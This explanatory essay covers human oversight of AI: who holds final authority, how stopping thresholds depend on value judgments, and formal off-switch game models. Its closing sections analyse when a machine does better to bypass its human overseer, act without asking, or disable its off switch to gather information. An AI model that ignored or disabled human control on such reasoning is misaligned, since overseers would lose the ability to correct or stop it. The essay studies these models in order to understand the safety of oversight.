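# Fallible humans as final decision-makers in AI oversight: authority and responsibility

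## What a final human decision-maker is for

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and can change or stop it. It has become a standard response to the risks of automated decisions. The European Union's AI Act requires it for every system the Act classes as high-risk. In the United States, more than forty government policies call for some human part in algorithmic decisions, according to a count by the researcher Ben Green cited in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). Green thinks such policies often lend legitimacy to faulty tools. *Humans in the Loop* also points out that the people who write these rules rarely say what they want the human to do.

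The usual reason for having a person make the final decision is that they will catch the machine's mistakes. Another reason is that certain decisions belong to people, who must answer for them, even when they are poor at catching mistakes. Confusing these reasons makes it easy to treat evidence that reviewers miss errors as proof that they should not make the final decision.

### In, on and over the loop

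Engineers and lawyers usually describe the person's position in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces a result and acts on it. A human in the loop approves each action before it takes effect, like a loan officer who must sign every refusal that a scoring program proposes. A human on the loop monitors the system as it acts and can intervene. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe a supervisor of this kind in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The supervisor oversees a fleet of driverless cars remotely and handles critical situations, while the cars make split-second decisions themselves.

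Somebody also sets the goals and limits before the system runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this person as "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance, perhaps without seeing any individual cases. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, similarly counts "upstream design authority" as a form of meaningful human involvement. An organisation can have someone over the loop to approve the system, someone on the loop to monitor it, and someone in the loop for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people, all at the same time.

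People cannot approve every action of AI agents that carry out long chains of actions by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. Somebody must still decide how much reliability is enough. In practice, ordinary customers do much of the approving, because commercial agents ask their users for permission as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this as blurring the distinction between user and overseer.

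Where the loop begins and ends depends partly on how the task is described. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. No human is in the loop if the task is only to move the car between floors, since lifts no longer have operators, but the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

### Catching errors and deciding what counts

That passenger would almost certainly miss a fraying cable. Nobody concludes that the maintenance engineer, who would spot it, should choose the floor.

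The engineer has the detection role, which is to notice when a particular output or action is wrong. The passenger has a small part of the authority role, which is to set purposes, acceptable losses, stopping thresholds and criteria, and to answer for them. A person can fail at detection and still hold authority. But anyone with authority depends on someone or something to detect errors, because a passenger who hasn't been told about the cable cannot sensibly decide whether to ride.

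*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps illustrate the four matters reserved to authority: a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has a bleed. A hospital that installs the tool has to decide its purpose, which might be to move urgent scans to the front of the queue or to let fewer radiologists read more scans. It also has to decide the acceptable loss, meaning the harm, or probability of harm, that an authorised person agrees to bear in return for a benefit. Here, that is the number of missed bleeds and needless interventions the hospital will accept in exchange for quicker diagnosis. It needs a stopping threshold, the level of evidence or measured risk at which staff must halt the tool or refer the matter to a person. Finally, it needs criteria, the written standards by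 which the tool passes or fails, and a rule about who may change them, because anyone free to rewrite the criteria after poor results can turn a failure into a pass. A radiologist's knowledge is relevant to all four decisions, but greater skill at reading scans would not settle any of them.

Whoever holds this authority can decide to stop, revise or continue. In the hospital example, a clinical lead stops the tool's use in the conditions where it has gone wrong, and a governance committee revises its use by limiting it to certain groups of patients. Continuing is also a decision, at least for someone who knows of a problem and has the power to act on it. When a named official records the choice to proceed despite a known remaining risk, the record is a risk acceptance. The final decision-maker is the person or body whose choice among the three takes effect unless a higher authority reverses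 it. A radiologist who replaces one of the tool's readings overrides it for one patient but does not decide whether its use will be stopped, revised or continued.

Detecting a disparity and deciding whether it is unfair can be very different tasks. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) imagine a system that picks candidates for job interviews, sold by a company that has set its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as unfair by the seller's standard. Finding this gap takes only simple arithmetic, but the overseer or a supervisor will often have to use discretion to decide whether a difference of one candidate is really unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier also ask whether the employer's overseer must accept the seller's view of fairness.

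Machines can also take over much of the work of detecting faults. In the final of a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems that were allowed no human help found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, accepts this result and argues that different models, conventional analysis tools and formal proofs can check one another's work for the kinds of fault they cover. Ghanem reserves for people authority over the specification (the statement of what the software ought to do), accountability, and a last-resort power to halt. The case for human authority over the specification is the strongest of these, and it does not depend on how well people detect faults. Every automatic check compares the software with the specification, so a mistake in the specification passes every check. The case for human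 accountability relies on current rules, which do not allow anyone to delegate accountability to a machine, and a legislature could change those rules.

A much older statement of the authority view circulates as a page from a 1979 IBM training course. It says that "A computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The date is plausible but unconfirmed. Willison (2025), *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post by someone who gave the 1979 date and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and found nothing, which proves little, since branch offices commonly produced material that nobody archived. IBM's website has since carried the line in Bonderud (2025), *AI decision-making*, which credits it to an "IBM Training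 Manual, 1979" with no archival reference.

The argument would apply even to a computer that never made mistakes. It is also missing a premise. To get from who can take the blame to who may decide, it has to assume that only someone who can answer for a decision should make it.

### Nine reasons to keep a person

Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a regulator might have in mind when requiring a human in the loop. They do not consider the list complete, and one person may fill several roles at once.

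| Role | What the person is there to do | Does it depend on catching errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong results, adjust for unusual cases, counter bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it breaks | Yes, for breakdowns |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | Give the affected person the respect of human attention | Not in its strong form |
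| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | No, though fair blame requires real power |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | No |
| Friction | Slow the system down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | No |

Most people picture the human's role as correcting the system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a program accuse claimants of fraud with no human involvement, and an audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong, which was much better but still very bad. A human can also correct a system by using information the system lacks. For example, a physician may know that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse the blood transfusion that a risk calculator's estimate assumes.

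Each role calls for different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies decisions needs to understand how the system reached them but doesn't need the power to alter them. For accountability, Crootof and colleagues accept that a person might legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person is what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", a role that requires no power. Elish's better-known term, "moral crumple zone", describes a human who is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails.

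The dignitary role has a stronger and a weaker version. Some hold that human attention is itself a form of respect, whatever it achieves. The weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, values the human for what he or she can do for the affected person, such as hearing an objection or taking account of circumstances. This version also relies on the corrective role.

Most of the nine roles, then, can still be filled by people who are bad at catching errors. This supports human authority less than it seems to, because a clerk who only slows a system down or keeps a job decides nothing about the system's purpose. Professionals also have an interest in presenting a "warm body" role, which protects their jobs, as a corrective one. If errors are the concern, a regulator could demand a better algorithm instead.

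The list does not name authority as a role because of how Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop. They use the term for an individual involved in a single, particular decision, because regulators think that way. This excludes people who set limits in advance. Crootof and colleagues call their own definition misleading, since it hides the engineers who set a driverless car's tolerance for risk and the employers who order drivers to use the software. Accountability is the listed role closest to authority, but some question that role too. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, distinguishes the overseer as "final decision-maker", as "system operator" and as "supply chain input", and argues that organisations use all three arrangements to manage their own efficiency and liability. On that view, including a person in the process may help the organisation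 more than it helps anyone who wants an answer from it.

### When oversight counts as effective

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people distinguish signals from noise, to oversight. They describe effective oversight as reliable error detection plus effective intervention, and they count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell bad outputs from good ones, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error on given evidence.

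Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who raises the alarm on slight suspicion might catch 18 of the 20 and hold up 98 sound outputs. If the same reviewer waited for stronger suspicion, they might catch 10 and hold up 5, though their ability to tell wrong outputs from sound ones had not changed. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a delay, and someone has to decide that. The need for such a decision is even clearer for unfairness, because Langer, Baum and Schlicker themselves note that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Their definition describes the detection role precisely, but it assumes that someone has the authority to make these decisions and does not describe that authority.

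Gaube and colleagues define oversight more broadly in the framework they built from the Dagstuhl seminar, as deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate risks sufficiently. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Detecting errors is one way to do that. Another is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The most demanding is synergy, in which people intervene on bad outputs and accept good ones, to the point where human and machine together outperform either alone. Some overseers correct single outputs as they appear, others study weeks of data and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. Under this framework, the committee that restricts the CT tool is an overseer even if its members never catch a misread scan.

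Even so, oversight is still measured by the harm it avoids, and much depends on what "sufficiently" means. The seminar's legal working group concluded that any threshold of sufficient oversight requires a normative judgment that legal criteria alone cannot supply. The framework allows people to make that judgment but does not specify who is entitled to make it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) ties effectiveness to responsibility more closely. It defines an effective overseer as someone with the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, self-control (not being drunk or exhausted, for instance) and the right intentions. At the seminar, Langer and Sterz argued that an overseer meets these conditions exactly when they are morally responsible and well-intentioned. If so, a person can be entitled to decide without being effective,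 but it would be unfair to blame them if they lacked the means or the knowledge.

Automation bias and rubber-stamping are different failures of oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without the time, information or power to reject them. Even an alert and sceptical reviewer may have no choice but to rubber-stamp, and automation bias can persist when reviewers have full power to reject outputs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants twenty minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, which left under fifteen seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer anyway and found it frustrating.

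European data protection regulators do not count a token review as human involvement. They expect a reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). Crootof and colleagues deliberately include people who merely rubber-stamp decisions, reasoning that the law puts many such people in place.

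### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Controlled experiments can measure what reviewers catch, how strongly a machine's advice sways them, and whether they check more carefully when they expect to be held accountable for the result. Goldenfein criticises such experiments as highly stylised, so records from deployed systems are a useful check. They show how often people override a system and in which direction, but seldom what would have happened otherwise. Neither experiments nor records can establish that anyone is entitled to decide, which takes philosophical and legal argument. Such argument, however, can't establish whether reviewers, such as a hospital's radiologists, are paying attention.

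Decision theory can show how a stopping threshold depends on the size of the possible losses and the accuracy of a prediction, but the size of those losses has to be estimated separately. Formal models can identify conditions under which it is better to leave the final decision to someone who makes mistakes, though their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions about those mistakes. Inquiries and court cases show who had power and who took the blame in far more detail than any experiment, but only after something has gone wrong. Clinical trials and safety engineering offer working examples of institutions that set stopping rules in advance and name the person who accepts a risk. These examples don't settle whether the same methods would work for AI. The written rules of governments and AI companies identify who may stop, revise or continue a system, but evidence of whether those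 people would use that power has to come from records and inquiries.

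## Decision theory: why accuracy alone cannot set a stopping threshold

Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's skill by d′ ("d prime"), the gap between the average strength of evidence in bad cases and in good ones, divided by the standard deviation (the typical scatter) of that evidence. The reviewer in the earlier example has a d′ of about 2.6 whether they raise the alarm on slight suspicion or only on stronger suspicion. The point at which they raise it is a separate quantity, which psychologists call the criterion, or c. This section calls it the "alarm line" to avoid confusion with a system's written criteria.

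Both d′ and the position of the alarm line can be calculated from simple counts. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of an observer who says "yes" on 47 of 60 trials that contain a signal and on 21 of 60 that don't. Converting those proportions to positions on a bell curve gives 0.784 and −0.385. The difference between them, 1.169, is d′, and the alarm line is at 0.385. The calculation doesn't consider how bad a mistake would be, so an experimenter can know how good a detector is without knowing where its alarm line should be.

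### When to stop a single case

Let p be the probability that a case will turn out harmful. Stopping a harmless case has a cost, S. Letting a harmful one through causes a loss, L. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)S and the expected cost of continuing is pL. Stopping is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)S, which rearranges to:

p > S / (S + L)

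If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, a decision-maker should stop when the probability of harm is above 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Someone facing a 3% chance of harm should therefore stop in the first case and continue in the second. Even if the 3% is perfectly accurate, they cannot work out from it how much worse a missed harm is than a needless stop.

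The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to S, so nobody has to assign either an absolute value. Both depend on what they are compared with. L is the extra harm from missing a bad case instead of catching it, which may be small even when the case itself is terrible. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives the example of a disease with no effective treatment, where a missed diagnosis may do the patient little extra harm.

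### Where to draw the alarm line

A detector often produces a score, such as how suspicious a scan looks, and no probability. Landy shows how to get from one to the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is harmful, once the score is known, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that score turns up in harmful cases than in harmless ones. It is worth raising the alarm when the resulting odds exceed S/L. If the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the alarm line is cd′ − d′²/2. Solving for c gives the best place for the line:

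c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × [ ln(P(safe)/P(harm)) + ln(V(safe)/V(harm)) ]

The line c is measured in standard deviations above the average score of a harmless case, and ln is the natural logarithm. P(safe) and P(harm) are the proportions of harmless and harmful cases. V(safe) is the benefit of leaving a harmless case alone instead of stopping it, and V(harm) is the benefit of stopping a harmful case instead of letting it through. They are the same quantities as S and L in the simple rule. (Landy labels the two kinds of case N, for noise, and S, for signal, which would clash with S for the cost of a needless stop.)

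The term d′/2 puts the line midway between the two averages, which is right when harmful and harmless cases are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad. The line should be higher when harm is rarer and lower when a miss is worse. Both adjustments apply to Landy's airport baggage screener, because bombs are very rare and missing one is a disaster.

In experiments that make one kind of case more common, or penalize one kind of mistake more heavily, people typically move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Landy also cites evidence that people are ill-equipped to choose a good threshold when one kind of case is rare. Even a reviewer who is good at spotting errors can have this weakness. It is a good reason to set the threshold in writing beforehand, as clinical trials do with their stopping boundaries, rather than leave each reviewer to judge it by feel.

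### One detector, four thresholds

If a monitor with a d′ of 2 screens 10,000 actions by an AI agent and 200 of them (2%) are harmful, the odds against harm are 49 to 1, and ln 49 is 3.89. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the value term is ln(1/100), or −4.61, and the threshold is c = 1 + ½(3.89 − 4.61), or about 0.64. The monitor then misses about 17 harmful actions and stops about 2,550 harmless ones. If a miss is 10 times as bad, c rises to about 1.79, and the monitor misses about 84 harmful actions and stops about 356 harmless ones. The table also gives results for ratios of 1 and 50.

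| Assumed badness of a miss (needless stop = 1) | Alarm line c | Harmful actions missed, of 200 | Needless stops, of 9,800 | Actions judged correctly | Expected loss if the true ratio is 100 (lowest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | 166 | 16 | 98.2% | 3.86 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 84 | 356 | 95.6% | 2.03 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 31 | 1,579 | 83.9% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 17 | 2,548 | 74.3% | 1.00 |

The detector is the same in every row, and only the value judgment differs. The row with the highest accuracy misses 166 of the 200 harmful actions, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, makes the same point about cancer, noting that a model that declares every patient healthy scores very high on accuracy but is useless. Choosing the most accurate threshold amounts to deciding that a miss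 is no worse than a false alarm, and hardly anyone believes that missing a cancer is no worse than wrongly diagnosing one.

The people who choose the ratio can be wrong too. The last column shows how their choice affects the expected loss when a miss is really 100 times as bad as a needless stop. Using 50 instead of 100 raises the loss by only about 9%, while using 10 doubles it. Too much caution also raises the loss. If the true ratio is 10 and the committee uses 100, the expected loss is about 2.3 times what it would be with the true ratio. So a committee needs to get the order of magnitude right, but it doesn't need a precise figure.

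A better detector can make up for a badly chosen ratio, but only if it is much better. Suppose the true ratio is 100, the committee uses 10, and engineers raise d′ from 2 to 2.5. The expected loss is still about 32% higher than with the old detector and the right ratio. Raising d′ to 3 makes the loss about 18% lower than that baseline, but correcting the ratio as well would nearly halve the remaining loss.

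All these figures assume that the rate of harmful actions is known, but for a new kind of system it may be a guess. Doubling the estimated rate from 2% to 4% moves the stopping threshold by almost the same amount as doubling the badness of a miss. A factual error about the rate can therefore do as much damage as a poor value judgment, though more data can correct only the factual error.

### Does the expert have to choose?

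Philosophers of science have argued about such thresholds since the 1950s under the name of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence. The standard argument comes from *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough to accept one. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. In Rudner's example, anyone would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

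Rudner asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know why they thought that probability was high enough, and whether anyone had consciously asked the question. A threshold that nobody discusses still rests on a value judgment, which Rudner thought was made haphazardly.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the premise that scientists accept hypotheses. Take the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A physician is deciding whether to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian is deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. The evidence might be strong enough to justify inoculating the monkey but not the child, so a scientist who gave a single verdict for both would fail one of them. According to Jeffrey,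 the scientist should give both the same probability that the hypothesis is true and let each decide according to what is at stake.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that announcing a probability of 97% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 97%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses, but conceded that the objection was weighty and might even be fatal to the view of scientists as suppliers of probabilities. That view also fits poorly with ordinary science. Jeffrey noted that electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities to them.

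The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Karaca discusses, later argued that scientists run inductive risk when they choose methods and interpret data, well before they accept any theory. For example, when a pathologist has to call a borderline tissue sample cancerous or healthy, that call affects the final probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Steele argues that these scientists have to make value judgments, for fundamental pragmatic reasons.

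The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a different objection in papers of 1960 and 1962. He agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. In his view, someone who only wants the truth can demand more or less evidence, as a matter of scientific caution, without considering how a mistake might harm anyone. Only decisions about action need the ethical judgment.

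It makes little difference to a stopping threshold who is right. Halting a system is an action, so Levi's exemption for belief does not cover it. Jeffrey's reply leaves the choice of threshold to someone else. The physician and the veterinarian each still have to decide how much risk is too much, and they cannot work that out from the scientist's probability. An AI system whose probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 3% of the cases it rates at 3% turn out harmful, comes close to Jeffrey's ideal scientist. Its users, like the physician, still have to choose the threshold.

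Setting a threshold without estimating how common harm is still requires a figure for each loss. Jeffrey discusses the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, which needs no such estimate. It selects the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest, so it can't be applied until each loss has a figure. Jeffrey also thought the rule far too pessimistic for general use, since it treats nature as a malevolent opponent.

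### When the values are inside the model

Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that the threshold comes after the evidence, but Karaca argues that with many machine-learning classifiers it comes earlier. Karaca's example is a bank's model that sorts loan applicants into low and high risk. The model adds up weighted factors such as income, savings and past repayments, and approves anyone whose total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold to minimise the total cost of mistakes on past cases, without fitting those cases too closely. Before training, somebody has to enter the cost of refusing a good customer and the cost of lending to a bad one. A bank that values growth will assign a higher cost to refusals, and a bank that values security will assign a higher cost to bad loans, so the same data will produce different models.

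Karaca concludes that modellers must make social value judgments to build such a model at all. They also have to decide whether the finished model is good enough for its purpose. Karaca still agrees with Jeffrey that how closely the model's predictions match a given set of test cases is a purely factual question.

For Karaca, treating all errors as equally bad simply means aiming for maximum accuracy, but Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that the evidence doesn't force that choice either. The top row of the table shows what that choice can lead to.

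The argument is weaker against systems that report probabilities. Karaca's loan model gives only a yes or a no, so the bank can't change the balance of mistakes without changing the model. If the model estimated each applicant's probability of default, the bank could set its own threshold and revise it without retraining the model. Developers who want customers to hold the authority role therefore have a practical reason to supply probabilities. This matters most when one model has several uses. Sterkenburg recounts the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's example of a program that distinguishes human shapes from other objects. Most people would tolerate far more mistakes from it in an office light switch than in a self-driving car.

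### Prediction and judgment

Economists similarly distinguish estimating what will happen from deciding how much it matters. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, call the second task judgment. They assume it takes effort, because someone has to work out the payoff in each possible situation. They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, and that better prediction makes judgment more valuable if the judgment isn't too difficult. In complex environments, the effect depends heavily on whether better predictions allow the decision to be automated.

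Their slides for a 2018 workshop, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, show how better prediction can make some human judgment redundant and some more important. A doctor who finds a suspicious mass can order an invasive procedure, which is the safe choice, or wait for more symptoms, which is the risky one. When scans are hard to read, the procedure is the default, and judgment is useful for spotting patients who would do better to wait. Once scans are reliable, waiting becomes the default for many patients, and judgment is useful for spotting those for whom waiting has a hidden downside.

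This gives human authority only limited support, because Agrawal and colleagues divide labour according to who can do each task more cheaply. If judgment is only the work of figuring out payoffs, a machine might one day do that more cheaply too.

### Could an AI infer the right threshold?

A serious objection to leaving thresholds to people is that an AI system might set them better than a committee. The system could interview patients, study thousands of past decisions and estimate how much worse people think a miss is than a false alarm. It could then set the threshold exactly where the formula puts it. People set thresholds poorly, and getting the ratio of these two harms badly wrong can double the losses.

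Kaivanto and Steel illustrate the inference by running the formula backwards from a convention in many sciences, which calls a result significant if it would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time. For a test with a d′ of 2, this threshold is the best one only if the odds against the hypothesis, multiplied by the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative, equal 3.63. If half of all hypotheses are true, the convention makes sense for someone who thinks a false positive is 3.6 times as bad as a false negative. If only one in eleven is true, it makes sense for someone who thinks a false negative is nearly three times as bad as a false positive. Kaivanto and Steel note that these values would justify the convention, but that people may have adopted it for other reasons.

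An AI trying to infer a reviewer's values from their behaviour would face the same ambiguity. In the earlier example, if the reviewer believes that 2% of actions are harmful, a line at 0.64 implies that they consider a miss 100 times as bad as a needless stop. If they believe 10% are harmful, the same line implies a ratio of about 18, and if 1%, about 200. People also tend to move the line too little, which would distort the AI's estimate further. A reviewer who moves it only half as far from the midpoint as they should would appear to hold a ratio of 70 when their real ratio is 100, or 22 when it is 10.

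These are technical problems, and an AI could reduce them by asking people directly what they believe and value. But if Agrawal and colleagues are right that judgment takes work, many people will have no settled view of a harm they have never had to think about. Asking them would then partly create the values the AI was supposed to discover, and their answers could depend on how it asked.

Better methods of inference would still not settle whose losses count. Kaivanto and Steel describe a 1971 study in which Lusted asked physicians to value correct and incorrect tuberculosis diagnoses. The physicians were asked about the value to the patient and to society, but also about their own self-esteem, their reputation with colleagues, and their professional fee. Lusted's final figure treated a false alarm as only 1/400 as bad as a missed case. Even a perfect inference from those answers would reproduce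 the weight that physicians gave to their own reputations. Karaca's loan model has the same gap, because it weighs errors according to the bank's appetite for risk, which need not reflect what an applicant loses when wrongly refused a mortgage.

Applying the same ratio to every group can still lead to different treatment. Kaivanto and Steel apply Lusted's figure to a test with a d′ of 1. At the tuberculosis rate they assume for the United States, the best threshold flags fewer than 2% of healthy people and catches only about one in seven sick people. At the much higher rate in Lusaka province, Zambia, the best threshold flags about 78% of healthy people and catches 96% of sick people. Tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in American prisons as in the general population. Kaivanto and Steel argue that testing prisoners with the general population's threshold can be interpreted as placing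 a lower value on prisoners' lives.

Suppose, finally, that an AI has learned everyone's values perfectly. The people whom the agent's mistakes would harm think a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, and the people who rely on its work think it is 10 times as bad. The average of these views depends on which error is used as the unit. If a needless stop counts as one unit for everyone, a miss is on average 55 times as bad, and the monitor misses about 29 harmful actions. If a miss counts as one unit for everyone, a needless stop counts as 1/100 for one group and 1/10 for the other. The average is 0.055, which makes a miss about 18 times as bad, and the monitor misses about 61. Both calculations weight the groups equally and use the same accurate information. To choose between them, someone has to decide how one group's losses compare with the other's, and who is entitled to decide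 that is a philosophical and legal question.

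## Formal models: when to leave the last word to someone who errs

An AI system that is unsure what a person values can act on its best guess, or it can propose an action and wait for an answer. Waiting gains nothing if the answer is unrelated to what is good for the person, and it can do harm if the person often answers wrongly. Several mathematical models show when waiting is still the better choice.

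### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a machine that is considering a single action. The action has some value, U, to a person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a rough idea of it. The machine moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once without consulting the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
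- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

The machine's payoff is the person's payoff, so it gains nothing from staying on for its own sake.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and uses the switch when U is negative, so waiting keeps every possible gain and replaces every possible loss with zero. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as the assistant can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth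 18.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use Δ ("delta") for the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options. They prove that Δ is never negative when the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a machine that is 99% sure should wait. But a machine that is completely certain of U has nothing to learn from the person, so any chance of human error is a reason to bypass them. The machine must also treat the use of the switch as evidence about U. If it assumes that the person's use of the switch is unrelated to whether the action is good or bad, waiting can never beat the better of the other two options.

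### When the person makes mistakes

To allow for mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that the person allows an action of value U with probability π(U). In their main example, π rises smoothly from near 0 for terrible actions to near 1 for excellent ones, so the person errs mostly when little is at stake. The machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is then:

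Δ = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|Pr(C)

C is the event that the person corrects the machine, overriding what it would have done on its best guess, and Pr(C) is the probability of a correction. |μ| is the average loss from overriding that best guess at random. The product Pr(C)|μ| is the expected loss from the person's corrections if they were unrelated to the action's true value.

σ² is the variance of the machine's beliefs, a measure of its uncertainty. π̇ is the slope of π, or how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as the action gets better, and E[π̇] is the average slope over the values of U that the machine considers possible. The product σ²E[π̇] is the benefit of the person's corrections falling more often on bad guesses than on good ones. The machine should wait when this benefit is greater than the cost.

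The formula also works for other kinds of human error. Suppose the machine's best guess is that an action is worth 10. The person makes their own estimate, with an error that follows a bell curve, and allows the action if the estimate is positive.

| Machine's uncertainty (σ) | Typical error in the person's estimate | Benefit of corrections that track the truth | Cost if corrections were random | Δ |
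|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.2 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

How accurate a person must be to be worth consulting depends on how uncertain the machine is. A person whose typical error is 10 is not worth consulting when the machine's uncertainty is 10, but is well worth consulting when the machine's uncertainty is 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler understands little about driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

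Designers could try to guarantee deference by making machines extremely uncertain, but a machine that is less sure than its evidence warrants is less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. In the game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. With other sources, it might do better to disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

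Neth shows that even a small chance of human error can remove the incentive to wait. Suppose the assistant is more confident about the hotel and believes that booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking outright is now worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If the chance that she answers wrongly or the assistant mishears her is more than about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking. It would lose nothing by learning her answer if it could then ignore it, but deferring to her means giving up that option.

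This is a serious problem for the off-switch game as a safety measure. The game's appeal was that nobody would have to specify human preferences correctly, because the machine would always defer. Neth points out that once people can err, deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences, and these beliefs are probably just as hard to specify. Neth also doubts that every machine would value information as the theorem requires. For example, a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with an imperfectly rational person, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the third row of the table shows that uncertainty alone is not enough.

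### How accurate a reviewer has to be

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, do without the bell curves. They treat a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite of their real preferences. The machine's best choice then depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case. The value of waiting is:

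P(good) × P(allowed if good) × gain − P(bad) × P(allowed if bad) × loss

(The printed theorem has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.) Unlike the person in the original game, the person here can be as likely to err when the stakes are high as when they are low.

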